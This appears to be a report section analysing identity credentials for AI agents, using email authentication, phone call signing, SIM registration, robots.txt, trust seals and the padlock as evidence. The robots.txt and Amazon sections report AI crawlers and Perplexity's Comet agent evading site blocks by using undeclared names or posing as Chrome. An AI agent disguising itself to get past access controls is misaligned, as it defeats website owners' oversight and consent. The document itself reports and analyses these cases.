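Agent credentials are too new to have a track record, but companies and governments have tried identity rules on emails, phone calls, SIM cards and web crawlers. Each case allows a rough comparison of before and after the rules. None has a proper control group, so other changes, such as better spam filters, may explain part of any result.

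### Email

Email originally let anyone put any sender's address on a message. Three measures now make that harder. With SPF, the owner of a domain publishes a list of the IP addresses that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server adds a cryptographic signature. With DMARC, the domain's owner tells receiving servers what to do with mail that fails those checks. All three depend on control of a domain name, as Web Bot Auth does. A spammer can buy a domain as easily as anyone else.

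Some spammers adopted sender authentication early. In 2004 the email security firm CipherTrust analysed about two million messages that more than 1,000 of its customers had received since May, according to TechNewsWorld's *Survey Finds Spammers Embracing Sender Authentication*. LinuxSecurity reported that only about 5% came from domains with a valid sender record, and that slightly more of those were spam than legitimate mail. eWeek put the excess of spam at 38% and reported that spammers were adopting SPF, a sender-record standard, faster than legitimate senders.

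The figures don't show that spammers adopted the records faster than honest senders, because most email may already have been spam. Suppose spam made up 70% of the two million messages, or 1.4 million. About 100,000 messages had a valid record, of which roughly 58,000 were spam and 42,000 were honest. Then about 4% of the spam had a valid record (the infiltration rate, *q*), compared with 7% of the honest mail (the participation rate, *s*). A valid record would still give a filter slight evidence that a message was honest, even though most messages with one were spam. Spam was more likely than honest mail to have a valid record only if it made up less than 58% of all mail.

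Other measurements vary widely. MX Logic, another email security firm, found that 16% of more than 400,000 spam messages it filtered over six days came from domains with SPF records, according to iTnews' *Spammers using new email authentication protocol*, but eWeek gave the company's figure as 10%. Both security firms counted only mail sent to their own customers. Bortzmeyer (2004), in *Spammers Skirt IP Authentication Attempts*, called the CipherTrust story "very weak" and found SPF records uncommon in his own spam. He noted that spammers had no reason to hurry while few sites checked the records. The studies show that spammers could join the tier of senders with SPF records, but not how many would once more sites checked them.

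Unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 75% after Gmail required all senders to use some form of authentication, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). In 2024 Google and Yahoo introduced stricter rules for bulk senders, which Google defines as those sending more than 5,000 messages to Gmail addresses in a day. Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* explains that many bulk senders had badly configured systems, which let attackers hide among them. This is the argument for sorting honest traffic so that the rest is easier to examine. If a bulk sender ignores the rules, Gmail slows down its mail and returns an error code naming the missing check, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*.

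Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a reduction of 265 billion in 2024, and that 50% more bulk senders followed good security practice. If the first two figures cover the same period, about 143 billion unauthenticated messages remained. Valimail sells email authentication, but the figures are Google's. Such a large change soon after the rule is good evidence that the rule made senders authenticate.

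The fall in unauthenticated mail is much weaker evidence that fewer people fell for scams. The count drops when scammers give up, but also when scammers or newsletters set up SPF. Suppose Gmail receives 900 newsletters and 100 scam emails without authentication. If 650 of the newsletters then authenticate and the scammers change nothing, the count falls by 65% and just as many scams arrive as before. Some of the real fall certainly came from honest senders setting up authentication, since Valimail saw 2.5 million domains publish new authentication records in the first 60 days of 2024.

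The number of scams that reach people would be a better measure. Before the new rules, Google said that Gmail blocked nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day and stopped more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. That implies that up to about 15 million a day got through. Those are the messages that can harm people, and the results that Valimail relays don't show whether their number changed. The 265 billion messages also equal only about 18 days of Gmail's blocked mail.

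Websites would probably benefit less than Gmail from requiring authentication, because an agent they refuse can come back disguised as a human visitor. A sender who won't authenticate has no other way into a Gmail inbox, since every message arrives as an email.

### Phone calls

American phone companies use a system called STIR/SHAKEN to counter spoofing, in which a caller makes a false number appear on the recipient's screen. The company that puts a call onto the network signs it and states how much it knows about the caller. The company that delivers the call can check the signature and use the statement when deciding whether to block the call or label it as spam.

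The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone regulator, defines the three signing levels in *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026). At level A, the phone company knows its customer and has verified that the customer may use the number. At level B, it knows the customer but hasn't verified that the customer may use the number. Level C is for calls whose origin it can't vouch for, such as those it passes on from abroad.

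The newest monthly figures come from TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). TransNexus sells software for blocking robocalls, which are automated calls that play a recorded or artificial voice, and collects data from hundreds of phone companies that use its products. TransNexus reported the numbers in the first two columns, except those in the bottom row, and the rest are calculated from them.

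| Signing level | Share of all calls | Robocalls among these calls | Share of all robocalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% | About 17% |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% | About 7% |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% | About 20% |
| Unsigned, or no level listed | 52.5% | About 3.5% | About 57% |

By this calculation, about 43% of robocalls arrived signed, compared with 48% of other calls. Treating every signed call as trustworthy would achieve almost nothing, because *q* (43%) is nearly as high as *s* (48%). Trusting only level A calls looks more useful, because about 34% of other calls had that level, compared with only 17% of robocalls. These estimates assume that TransNexus included unsigned calls when it found that 3.2% of calls were robocalls, as its wording suggests.

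The FCC cites far worse figures for illegal calls. Numeracle, a company that works on caller identity, told the FCC in October 2025 that 48% of illegal calls had level A. If that is right, and only about a third of honest calls have it, relaxing checks on level A calls would help criminals more than honest callers. The American Bankers Association found that more than half of 12,900 calls that illegally spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers had level A or B. None of those calls should have received level A, which is supposed to mean that someone verified the number.

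The companies behind these figures counted different things. Many robocalls are legal, and a sample of calls that impersonate banks leaves out most other fraud. Level A may therefore be a fair sign that a call isn't a robocall but a poor sign that it isn't a scam.

Each phone company decides how carefully to check its own customers, which is part of the problem. Lingo Telecom gave level A to 3,978 spoofed robocalls that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice. Lingo had relied on its customer's general promise to use only numbers the customer had a right to. In data from the first half of 2025, Transaction Network Services (TNS) found that some of the largest carriers had given level A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, while other carriers had given it to 57%.

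Companies that sign large numbers of robocalls have little reason to choose a level below A. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025) reports that the worst offenders gave level A to 89.4% of the calls they signed. By August 2026, the figure for the ten worst had fallen to 71%, but level A also made up about 71% of all calls with a listed level, so how often a company claimed level A did not help identify the ten worst.

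### Opting out of signed calls

A caller can avoid a STIR/SHAKEN signature and still get calls through, although the missing signature may count against those calls in a company's spam analysis. STIR/SHAKEN works only on internet-based phone networks, so calls that pass through older equipment can arrive unsigned, and the FCC has exempted some companies from signing. The share of calls that arrived signed rose from 38.0% in September 2025 to a record 54.8% in August 2026. The FCC has proposed ending most of the exemptions and forbidding companies to accept unsigned calls from internet-based networks.

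Criminals also face little risk of being removed after they join. A phone company needs a token from the system's governing body to get the certificates it signs with. According to STI-GA (2026), the governing body's own report, 99 companies lost their tokens in 2025 for not paying fees, 99 for not supplying revenue data, and seven after the FCC deleted their entries from its database of companies with plans against robocalls. So about 97% of the revocations were over fees or paperwork. The FCC says the governing body has never permanently revoked a token on its own initiative for any other reason. It has acted on some complaints about false signing levels, but the companies fixed the problem and kept their tokens or got them back.

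Revoking carriers' tokens more actively might work well, because a few companies carry most of the illegal calls. ZipDX, a conference-call company that tracks robocalls, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had analysed and 45 accounted for 90%. More than 1,900 companies can sign calls. But a carrier that loses its token may start again under a new name, and the smallest companies pay only $450 in annual fees. Spread over ten million calls, the fee is less than a hundredth of a cent per call, so even a spammer with very thin margins could recover it. The FCC therefore wants phone companies to check who owns the companies that send them calls, whether those owners have been under investigation, and whether their addresses are real places of business.

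The FCC believes that vague rules about what a company must check are the primary cause of false signing levels, but it also believes that dishonest companies are the main cause. The two causes need different remedies, because clearer rules would help careless companies, while dishonest ones would keep claiming level A until someone removed them.

### Did Americans get fewer robocalls?

The evidence on total robocalls is mixed. ScamVerify, citing the consumer group U.S. PIRG, puts the 2025 total at 29 billion, a four-year high. Phone companies had been using STIR/SHAKEN for about four years by then. Complaint numbers are more encouraging over the longer term. Orrick's *FTC reports to Congress on National Do Not Call Registry* (2026) reports 2.6 million complaints to the Federal Trade Commission in fiscal year 2025, more than the year before, but complaints about illegal robocalls were still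 far below their 2017 peak. The FCC counts complaints separately and received 906,622 between 2020 and 2024. In Compliance's *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report* describes this as a significant decrease.

Complaints could have fallen because people received fewer calls, their phones labelled more calls as spam, or they stopped bothering to complain. Call volume can also rise while losses fall, if people stop answering unknown numbers. Neither complaints nor call volume shows how many robocalls there would have been without signing. The evidence rules out a large and lasting fall in robocalls, but a modest benefit is still possible.

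Signing calls does make it easier to find the company that let a call in. Until recently, a phone company could have its calls signed under another company's certificate. The FCC now requires each company to use its own, and more than 550 new companies joined the system in 2025. STI-GA says this speeds up tracing, though it gives no figures. But according to a complaint in the FCC's record, other phone companies kept carrying calls from SK Teleco, a small carrier, after repeated traces had linked it to scams.

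STIR/SHAKEN is probably the closest of the four cases to Web Bot Auth. In both, an intermediary signs for many customers, recipients accept unsigned traffic, and a signature is only as informative as the intermediary's checks. Web Bot Auth has no equivalent of STIR/SHAKEN's A, B and C levels, so a website can't tell from the signature how well, if at all, the intermediary knows its customer.

### SIM cards

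By early 2021, 157 governments went further and required some proof of identity before people could use a prepaid SIM card, according to Privacy International's *Timeline of SIM Card Registration Laws*. In principle this stops anyone from opting out and still having a phone number, but a criminal can get someone else to buy the card, as Statewatch's *UK history repeats itself with calls to introduce mandatory SIM registration* notes.

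GSMA's *Mandatory Registration of Prepaid SIM Users* (2013), from the trade association of mobile network operators, found no evidence that registration reduces crime. It reports that the United Kingdom, the Czech Republic, Romania and New Zealand had considered and rejected registration. GSMA's *Mandatory Registration of Prepaid SIM Cards* (2016) again reported no empirical evidence that registration directly reduces crime. In 2012, the European Commission asked member states for evidence of benefits. After reading their replies, it concluded that a common European rule would help neither criminal investigations nor the common market.

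Mexico's first register of mobile phone users is the best-known failure. It began in 2008 or 2009, depending on the source, and Mexico abolished it about three years later. The GSMA says an official assessment found that it hadn't helped to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. Biometric Update's *Mexico’s national biometric register of mobile phone users proposal advances* reports that someone obtained the database and offered it for sale on the black market. Criminals could then have used the data to find the phone users the register was meant to protect.

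Registration can also produce more false identities. Privacy International's *SIM Card Registration* reports that Pakistan's rule led to a black market in unregistered cards and a rise in identity fraud. GSMA's *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIMs* warns that criminals may seek out stolen or fraudulently registered cards. An investigator who traces such a card finds an innocent person, and a website that traces a hijacked agent to its user might do the same.

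This evidence is weaker than it looks because the sources aren't independent. Statewatch and Privacy International, which both campaign against surveillance, rely on the GSMA for the claim that registration doesn't reduce crime, and the GSMA represents companies that have to pay for registration. More importantly, the lack of evidence that registration works doesn't show that it fails. Governments often introduce registers because they are worried about crime, so crime may keep rising afterwards even if registration slows the increase. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare similar places that introduced registration at different times, and none of these sources cites a study that did so.

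Registration may also affect some crimes more than others. Photo ID rules probably make mass abuse more expensive in Japan and Australia, where fake phone-verified accounts cost the most, but the added expense would matter little to a kidnapper who needs one phone for one call. So Mexico's assessment of its register as a tool against crime doesn't show whether registration reduces spam.

### Web crawlers

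Website owners use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone. The file lists bots by name but can't verify their identity, so a bot can ignore it or give a false name. Robots.txt is therefore an example of a rule without an identity scheme to support it.

Website owners have relied on the file much more since AI crawlers arrived. According to *terms.txt* (2026), there were almost no restrictions on these crawlers in April 2023. A year later, restrictions covered more than 5% of the text in the web collections studied, and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites.

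How well bots obey is harder to establish. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced a permissive robots.txt file with stricter versions. They asked bots to wait 30 seconds between pages in one version, to visit only certain pages in another, and asked most bots to stay away entirely in a third. They then compared each bot's behaviour with its behaviour under the permissive file. This is better than counting violations, because a slow bot might wait 30 seconds between pages without ever reading the request. The bots complied selectively. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) reviews earlier research, which found that major AI crawlers generally respect the file, while AI bots as a whole comply moderately.

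Spoofing accounts for some of that apparent disobedience. Suppose a site receives 1,000 requests that claim to come from a well-known AI crawler. The real crawler sends 900 and obeys every rule, while impostors send 100 and obey none. The site would measure 90% compliance and blame the crawler's operator for the impostors' violations. If the real crawler signed its requests, the site could tell them apart from the fakes. But signatures on honest bots don't help the site count violations by a crawler that calls itself Chrome. Those violations are missing from the crawler figures, which makes AI bots look better behaved than they are.

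At least one AI company has apparently used both approaches. In August 2025, Cloudflare reported that Perplexity, the AI search company, was fetching pages from sites that had blocked its declared crawler. According to *terms.txt*, the requests used undeclared names and came from changing networks. Cloudflare sells protection against bots, so it has an interest in such findings, but this behavior is to be expected when sites block a crawler by a name that is easy to change. Perplexity and Anthropic have also reportedly renamed crawlers after sites blocked the old names (Srinivasan, 2026, *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement*).

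These cases complicate the division between honest operators and bad ones. Perplexity is a well-known company with a public address, and it isn't trying to steal card numbers. It could easily comply with an identity rule but may have commercial reasons not to.

### Amazon and Perplexity

Perplexity's dispute with Amazon concerns an agent rather than a crawler. The agent, part of Perplexity's Comet browser, can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon says the two companies agreed in 2024 to pause this kind of shopping, and that Perplexity later resumed it with Comet's agent disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*. Amazon sued in November 2025. Perplexity called the suit an attempt to keep customers from using an agent that doesn't look at Amazon's advertising.

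In March 2026 a federal judge temporarily barred Perplexity's Comet agent from Amazon, finding "strong evidence" that it had broken a computer-hacking law. An appeals court lifted the ban in August, deciding that Perplexity's users, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports, and the lawsuit continues.

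The case shows how little a website can do by law when an agent doesn't identify itself. Amazon knew which company had made the agent, objected in writing and sued, but nine months later it had no ban in force. Srinivasan, writing before either ruling, argued that sites would have a stronger legal case if they required cryptographic credentials, because US courts ask whether someone got past a technical barrier, not just a written policy. That may still be true, but the appeals court's reasoning raises another problem. If the customer is the one gaining access, a customer with a valid Amazon password may already be past the barrier, whatever browser the agent claims to be.

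### Consequences, vetting and revocation

The cases differ in whether there were consequences for not having an identity, whether anyone vetted the identities, and whether abusers lost theirs. Email appears twice in the table because its rules changed so much.

| Scheme | Consequence of having no identity | Vetting | Revocation for abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email in 2004 | Almost none, because few receivers checked | None beyond control of a domain | None in common; each receiver kept its own filters |
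| Bulk email to Gmail since 2024 | Gmail slows the mail down | None beyond control of a domain | None in common; each receiver keeps its own filters |
| US phone calls | Weak; most unsigned calls still go through | Each phone company checks its own customers, often badly | Rare |
| SIM registration | No phone service | An identity check, which a straw buyer can pass | Unknown |
| robots.txt | None from the file itself | None | Impossible, because there is no identity to revoke |

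How many people join seems to depend on the consequences of not joining. Email authentication existed for two decades before Gmail's bulk-sender rule, but the 65% fall came when Gmail began to slow down unauthenticated mail. Phone call signing has spread more gradually, perhaps because unsigned calls still go through.

High participation doesn't by itself keep abusers out. Vetting and revocation also matter. Phone companies signed many illegal calls because some of them checked customers poorly and almost none lost the right to sign calls as a result. SIM registration had a strong consequence and an identity check, but a criminal could still use a card in someone else's name. Gmail's rule didn't require vetting, but Gmail still runs every message through its spam filter, so a scammer who authenticates gains little.

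Five cases are too few to separate these effects from the other differences between email and phone calls. None of the schemes combined a strong consequence, careful vetting and quick revocation, so the cases can't show how well a scheme with all three would work. They do suggest that if websites keep admitting unsigned agents and providers sign for customers they barely know, agent credentials will probably develop as phone signatures did, with better tracing, slowly rising participation and plenty of abuse from identified agents.

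Anyone running an identity scheme for AI agents could measure its effects sooner than the phone companies did. TransNexus can compare signed and unsigned robocalls because it sees both in the same traffic. A large network such as Cloudflare could do the same for agents by publishing each provider's share of confirmed abuse every month. To learn whether people are better off, the network would also have to count account takeovers and customers' financial losses, including those on sites that never asked for a credential.

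## What if compliance costs honest operators more than dishonest ones?

Stricter checks might have kept more illegal callers out of the phone system, but honest callers would have had to go through them too. If an agent credential takes a lot of money or paperwork to get, honest operators with little use for it will go without, while an attacker who expects a large profit will still get one. The identified tier can then have a larger share of dishonest members than it had when joining was easy.

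Economists call this adverse selection. George Akerlof's standard example, from 1970, is the market for used cars, in which sellers know whether a car is good and buyers don't. Suppose half the cars are good and worth $10,000 to a buyer, and half are bad and worth $4,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, $7,000. If owners of good cars won't sell for less than $8,000, they leave the market. Buyers then realise that only bad cars are left and offer $4,000.

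A website that can't tell which identified agents are honest is in the buyer's position, so it gives every identified agent the level of access that suits the average one. If attackers join, the site reduces that access. Some honest operators then decide that the credential isn't worth having, and their departure lowers the average trustworthiness of the remaining agents further.

Michael Spence showed in 1973 how a costly signal can prevent this. In his model of hiring, employers can't observe ability, but able people need less effort to earn a qualification. If only able people find the qualification worth the effort, employers can use it to identify them, even if the course teaches nothing useful. Similarly, a credential separates honest operators from dishonest ones only if its benefits exceed its cost for the honest but not for the dishonest.

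In Spence's model of hiring, education works as a signal because the people employers want to hire can get it more easily. Agent credentials may instead be easier for dishonest operators to get. Suppose a scheme asks for a security audit and proof of insurance. A small honest firm might pay $3,000 for them, while an attacker might pay $50 for forged documents and disappear before anyone checks them.

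### Raising the price of a credential

Even when everyone pays the same price, raising it can drive out honest operators. Suppose 1,000 honest operators want access to a group of websites. A credential is worth $50 a year to each of 700 hobbyists, $600 to each of 280 small firms and $40,000 to each of 20 large companies. There are also 200 spammers, each of whom could earn $5 from a credential before losing it. At $20 a year, all the honest operators join and all the spammers stay out. Raising the price above $50 would drive out the hobbyists without excluding any more spammers.

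Then 50 fraudsters notice that the websites check identified agents less carefully. Each can make $2,000 with a credential, so the $20 price doesn't deter them. The scheme's operators respond by raising the price.

| Yearly cost | Honest operators in the tier | Fraudsters in the tier | Fraudsters' share of the tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| $400 | 300 | 50 | 14% |
| $1,000 | 20 | 50 | 71% |
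| $2,500 | 20 | 0 | 0% |

The price separates honest operators from fraudsters again only when it passes $2,000, and by then 98% of the honest operators have left.

The share of fraudsters in the tier can also rise while the price stays the same. When the credential costs $400, websites may respond to the fraud by halving the privileges of identified agents. The credential is then worth $300 to a small firm and $1,000 to a fraudster, so the small firms leave, and fraudsters make up 71% of the tier.

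The damage looks smaller if we count traffic instead of operators. If the 20 large companies send 90% of honest agent traffic, the participation rate is still 90% after every other honest operator has left. The tier could still help reviewers find attackers, provided that less than 90% of malicious traffic gets into it. But the other 980 honest operators would be outside the tier, along with the spammers, and any stricter treatment of unidentified agents would apply to them too.

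### Website seals that attracted worse sites

In the early 2000s, websites could pay to display a seal from TRUSTe or BBBOnLine to reassure visitors. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether sites with these seals were more trustworthy than sites without them.

Edelman compared the two seals' membership lists with data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its software entered a new email address in each form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also took the programs that sites offered, installed them on virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Edelman, who served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, used its ratings for about half a million popular sites.

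SiteAdvisor marked 50 of the 924 TRUSTe sites (5.4%) as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal. About 0.38% of untrustworthy sites had a TRUSTe seal, compared with only 0.17% of trustworthy ones. Edelman shows that a seal should increase a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it, which was not true of TRUSTe's. For agent credentials, the same condition requires *s* to be higher than *q*.

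Complex sites might be more likely both to buy a seal and to fail SiteAdvisor's tests, so Edelman repeated the analysis using only sites with web forms or downloads. The association between the TRUSTe seal and untrustworthiness was weaker but still statistically significant.

TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes rated sites too harshly. It also said that two of the four sites Edelman had singled out were no longer in its programme, and that a database error had put a third on its customer list. SiteAdvisor did test for things TRUSTe's rules didn't cover, such as how much email a site sent. The study therefore shows that the seal attracted sites with practices visitors would dislike, but not that those sites broke TRUSTe's rules.

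BBBOnLine's privacy seal did better, with only three untrustworthy sites out of 287, or about 1%. At the rate for sites without the seal, about seven would have been untrustworthy, but that difference of four sites isn't statistically significant. Among sites with forms or downloads, Edelman's estimate for BBBOnLine is negative, though also not significant.

Edelman points to vetting to explain the difference between the seals. TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves, while BBBOnLine required membership of a local Better Business Bureau, a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and compliance with about three dozen privacy rules. Price doesn't explain the difference, because Edelman lists similar maximum fees of $7,999 a year for TRUSTe and $7,000 for BBBOnLine. (Datamation's *How trustworthy is the TRUSTe logo* gives a maximum of $5,000 for BBBOnLine.)

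TRUSTe also rarely punished its members. It had revoked only two seals in ten years, and after 3,416 complaints since January 2003 it had not required any member to make a change. TRUSTe earned fees only from sites it certified, so it had little short-term reason to be strict. Edelman suggests making certifiers liable for negligent decisions or publishing the complaints they receive.

TRUSTe's membership seems to have become less trustworthy as it grew. None of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, but about 1.8% were in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. (The 5.4% figure covers only members among the popular sites.) Edelman had to judge earlier members by their later behaviour, so the trend depends on his assumption that sites don't change much.

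BBBOnLine's careful vetting limited how many applicants it could certify. Its seal had a backlog and had issued only 631 certificates when it stopped accepting new applicants. The same organisation's Reliability seal had about 50,000 members, but it checked them less thoroughly and they were somewhat less trustworthy. A scheme for AI agents designed to have millions of members could face the same choice between careful checks and wide coverage.

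### Who certifies when some can comply more cheaply?

Vetting also costs some honest operators more than others. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models a rule under which a platform can't refuse a certified agent just because it is automated. To certify an agent, its provider has to invest enough to bring the agent's risk below a threshold. Each provider has a type, θ, and an investment of *i* costs it κ*i*²/(2θ), so a provider with twice the θ pays half as much for the same investment. Under Proposition 6, if the net gain from certification always rises with θ, providers above a cutoff certify and those below it don't.

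In Zhang and Xu's simulations, κ is 1.2 and an investment of *i* reduces an agent's risk to 0.15/(1 + 2*i*). A risk threshold of 0.05 therefore requires an investment of 1, which costs 0.6/θ. If certification is worth 2 to every provider in the model's units, before this cost, providers with θ above 0.3 certify. Lowering the threshold by 40%, to 0.03, doubles the required investment and raises its cost to 2.4/θ, so the cutoff for θ quadruples to 1.2.

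Zhang and Xu call this result "Adverse Selection Sorting", but θ measures how easily a provider can comply, not whether it is honest. A criminal group with good engineers could be above the cutoff and an honest student below it. Attackers may also gain more from certification. If it is worth 20 to an attacker instead of 2, they need a θ of only 0.12 to pass the stricter threshold. The model includes certifiers' mistakes only as random errors and leaves out applicants who lie.

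Zhang and Xu warn that certification can become an entry barrier instead of a safety screen if the standard is unnecessarily costly, opaque or discriminatory, or if platforms control it without review. They recommend published standards, fair reviews, refusals based on evidence, a right to appeal and regular updates.

### What joining costs an agent's operator

An operator who wants Cloudflare's customers to recognise an agent has to apply online, according to Cloudflare's *Verified bots*. If the application fails, the dashboard doesn't show why, so the operator has to ask Cloudflare's support staff.

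Some operators can't qualify however much they spend. In January 2025, Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy* required more than 1,000 requests a day across several domains, so that Cloudflare could find the bot in a sample of its traffic. A hobbyist's agent that makes 60 requests a day would fail that test, while a spammer who makes 100 attempts an hour, or 2,400 a day, would pass it by spreading them over a few sites. Agent Community adds that Cloudflare removes bots from the list if their traffic goes quiet and restores them when it returns, which could cause problems for a seasonal agent, such as one that people use only to file their taxes.

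The operator also has to protect its signing keys and replace them if they leak. Registering an IP address instead rarely works for small operators. tianpan.co's *Your Agent Is Someone Else's Bot Problem* (2026) notes that agents running in shared cloud browsers or on users' own devices lack stable addresses. Much of the compliance work costs the same however many users an agent has. If keys and paperwork cost $5,000 a year, a company with a million users pays half a cent per user, while a firm with 200 users pays $25 per user.

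Identification can also reduce users' privacy. Cloudflare is experimenting with a header that passes information about an agent's user to the website, so that the site can apply its rules to that person. An honest user may not want every shop to receive this information, while an attacker using someone else's identity gives up less of their own privacy.

Liability also falls more heavily on honest companies. Biometric Update reports that in a poll of 2,026 American adults by the fraud prevention firm Seon, 65% said they would hold the company behind an agent responsible for fraud. A credential makes that company easier to find and sue, while a fraudster with a false name and no assets has little reason to fear a lawsuit. A company with a credential would also have to build and run the user controls that Cloudflare plans to require.

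The largest cost may be lost customers. Cloudflare's Bryan Becker warns that people may switch to an agent that ignores the rules. Suppose a provider has 100,000 subscribers who each pay $10 a month, and 3% leave because its agent refuses jobs that a competitor's will do. The provider loses $360,000 a year, far more than it is likely to spend on an application.

However, some customers may prefer an agent with limits. Half of the people in Seon's poll were uncomfortable letting an agent use their card details. An agent that asks before it spends money might appeal to them, although people don't always act on what they tell pollsters.

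### Is a curated list gatekeeping?

Agent Community argues that Cloudflare's list is both quality control for its paying customers and gatekeeping for the rest of the web. Manual vetting and traffic minimums make the "verified" label more reliable, and Cloudflare can sell that reliability to large businesses. But if most websites rely on one company's list, new and niche agents start at a disadvantage. Agent Community wants to keep the signatures and add a neutral directory that doesn't depend on any one company.

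The website seals suggest that a neutral directory would still need to vet its members. Letting in everyone who fills out a form would help small operators but repeat TRUSTe's mistake. Cloudflare may have a better reason to be strict than TRUSTe did, because it sells protection to websites, which suffer if it lists an abusive agent. Cloudflare says it will remove the verified label from bots that abuse websites' trust. But it has less reason to worry about wrongly rejecting an honest hobbyist, who probably isn't a large customer.

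Cloudflare seems to recognise part of the danger. sysdesign-wiki's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), a summary of a Cloudflare post, gives the principle that anyone should be able to build their own browser or device and still use the web. A website that accepted agents only from a list of approved companies would violate the spirit of that principle. Giving a reason for each rejection and allowing appeals would make the list fairer without weakening its checks.

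### Keeping honest operators in

One way to keep honest operators in the tier is to make membership worth more to them. Cloudflare already recommends that most sites allow verified agents, but broad privileges also attract attackers. Websites can attract fewer of them by choosing privileges that honest operators value more than attackers do. In the invented case, suppose websites give identified agents faster access to product pages but keep full fraud checks on payments. The faster access raises the value of a credential to a hobbyist from $50 to $150, and the fraud checks cut its value to a fraudster from $2,000 to $90. At a price of $100, all the honest operators join and the fraudsters stay out. However, someone who copies whole websites would also value faster access to product pages.

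Insurance could provide a benefit that appeals mainly to legitimate businesses. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, suggest that insurers consider which audits an agent has passed, and perhaps refuse to cover agents that don't meet certain standards. A fraudster has little use for liability insurance, so a discount on it wouldn't make a credential more attractive to them. But the discount also wouldn't help a hobbyist who doesn't buy business insurance.

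Zhang and Xu mention subsidies and compliance bonds for when certification costs too much. With a bond, an operator pays a deposit and gets it back if the agent causes no trouble. Suppose the deposit is $3,000 and replaces the yearly fee. At 5% interest, it costs an honest operator $150 a year, while a fraudster loses all $3,000, which is more than the $2,000 a credential can earn. Small firms would join, but the bond would cost hobbyists more than the credential is worth to them. A 2% chance of wrongly losing the deposit would add $60 to the expected cost.

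Cheap credentials keep more hobbyists in the tier, and a company such as Browserbase can reduce their work by signing for them. Pseudonymous credentials would appeal to people who value privacy. But attackers also want cheap, private credentials. According to sysdesign-wiki, a system can offer only two of decentralisation, anonymity and accountability. Today's web is decentralised and anonymous, so it isn't accountable. Friedman and Resnick's single identifier for each person would make bans last, but operators would depend on whoever issues it.

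Websites can also require more identification only for risky actions, as the four identification levels in Cloudflare's framework allow. A hobbyist's agent could read product pages with a $5 credential and need an expensive one only to make payments. This keeps small operators in the tier for ordinary browsing, but the price could still keep some of them from offering payments. If a payment credential costs $2,500 and is worth $600 to a small firm, the firm's customers still have to check out by hand. Attackers will also look for harmful things they can do at the cheapest level, such as posting fake reviews.

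The remedies so far are voluntary. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, expect voluntary adoption to be insufficient and consider legal mandates. They propose the "A-corp", a registered legal entity that AI agents run but identifiable people own. An A-corp can own property, make contracts and be sued, and it acts only when an agent presents its digital certificate. Victims can trace the owner and claim the A-corp's assets, much as they could claim a bond, but an attacker could register an A-corp and keep almost no money in it.

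A mandate could include penalties for dealing through unregistered agents. Suppose an unregistered operator has a one-in-ten chance of paying a $1,000 fine. The expected fine is then $100, so a hobbyist who values a credential at $50 would pay up to $150 for one. A fraudster operating abroad under a false name is much less likely to pay the fine, so the penalty puts more pressure on honest operators than on dishonest ones.

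Fining businesses that serve unregistered agents would also put pressure on foreign attackers, but a small shop that can't tell agents from people might block honest customers to avoid a fine. Some hobbyists would stop using agents rather than register them. If 1,000 honest operators send equal amounts of traffic and the 700 unregistered ones quit, the participation rate rises from 30% to 100% with no new registrations.

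## Do verification marks make people less careful?

A scheme can have the right members and still do harm if people trust its credential too much. An agent's signature proves only that a request came from someone who holds a particular key. A shop's fraud manager might take it as proof that the agent's user means well, and switch off payment checks for signed agents. She might also assume that any visitor without an agent signature is a person.

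People can misread a verification mark without acting on it, and a mark that nobody notices can't make anyone careless. The evidence is better for websites than for agents, because browsers have displayed such marks since the 1990s and researchers have tested how people respond to them.

### The padlock

The padlock that browsers used to show next to a web address meant that the connection was encrypted, so outsiders couldn't read or alter data sent between the browser and the site. A site needed a certificate to get a padlock, and anyone who controls a domain can get an ordinary certificate. A criminal who registered a lookalike of a bank's domain could therefore get a padlock too.

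Many people took the padlock to mean more than that. Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) cites a 2021 study in which only 11% of participants understood exactly what it meant. In a test by Google's researchers, people shown an imaginary online shop looked at the padlock to decide whether the shop was trustworthy.

For a while, that misreading was roughly accurate, because few phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords, had a certificate. APWG, an industry group that tracks phishing, publishes figures from the security company PhishLabs in its *Phishing Activity Trends Report*. The table combines figures from several editions with the Chromium Blog's description of 2023.

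| Period | Share of phishing sites with an encrypted connection |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2016 | Under 3% |
| Third quarter of 2017 | Almost 25% |
| Fourth quarter of 2018 | 46% |
| First quarter of 2019 | 58% |
| Fourth quarter of 2019 | Almost 75% |
| 2023 | Nearly all |

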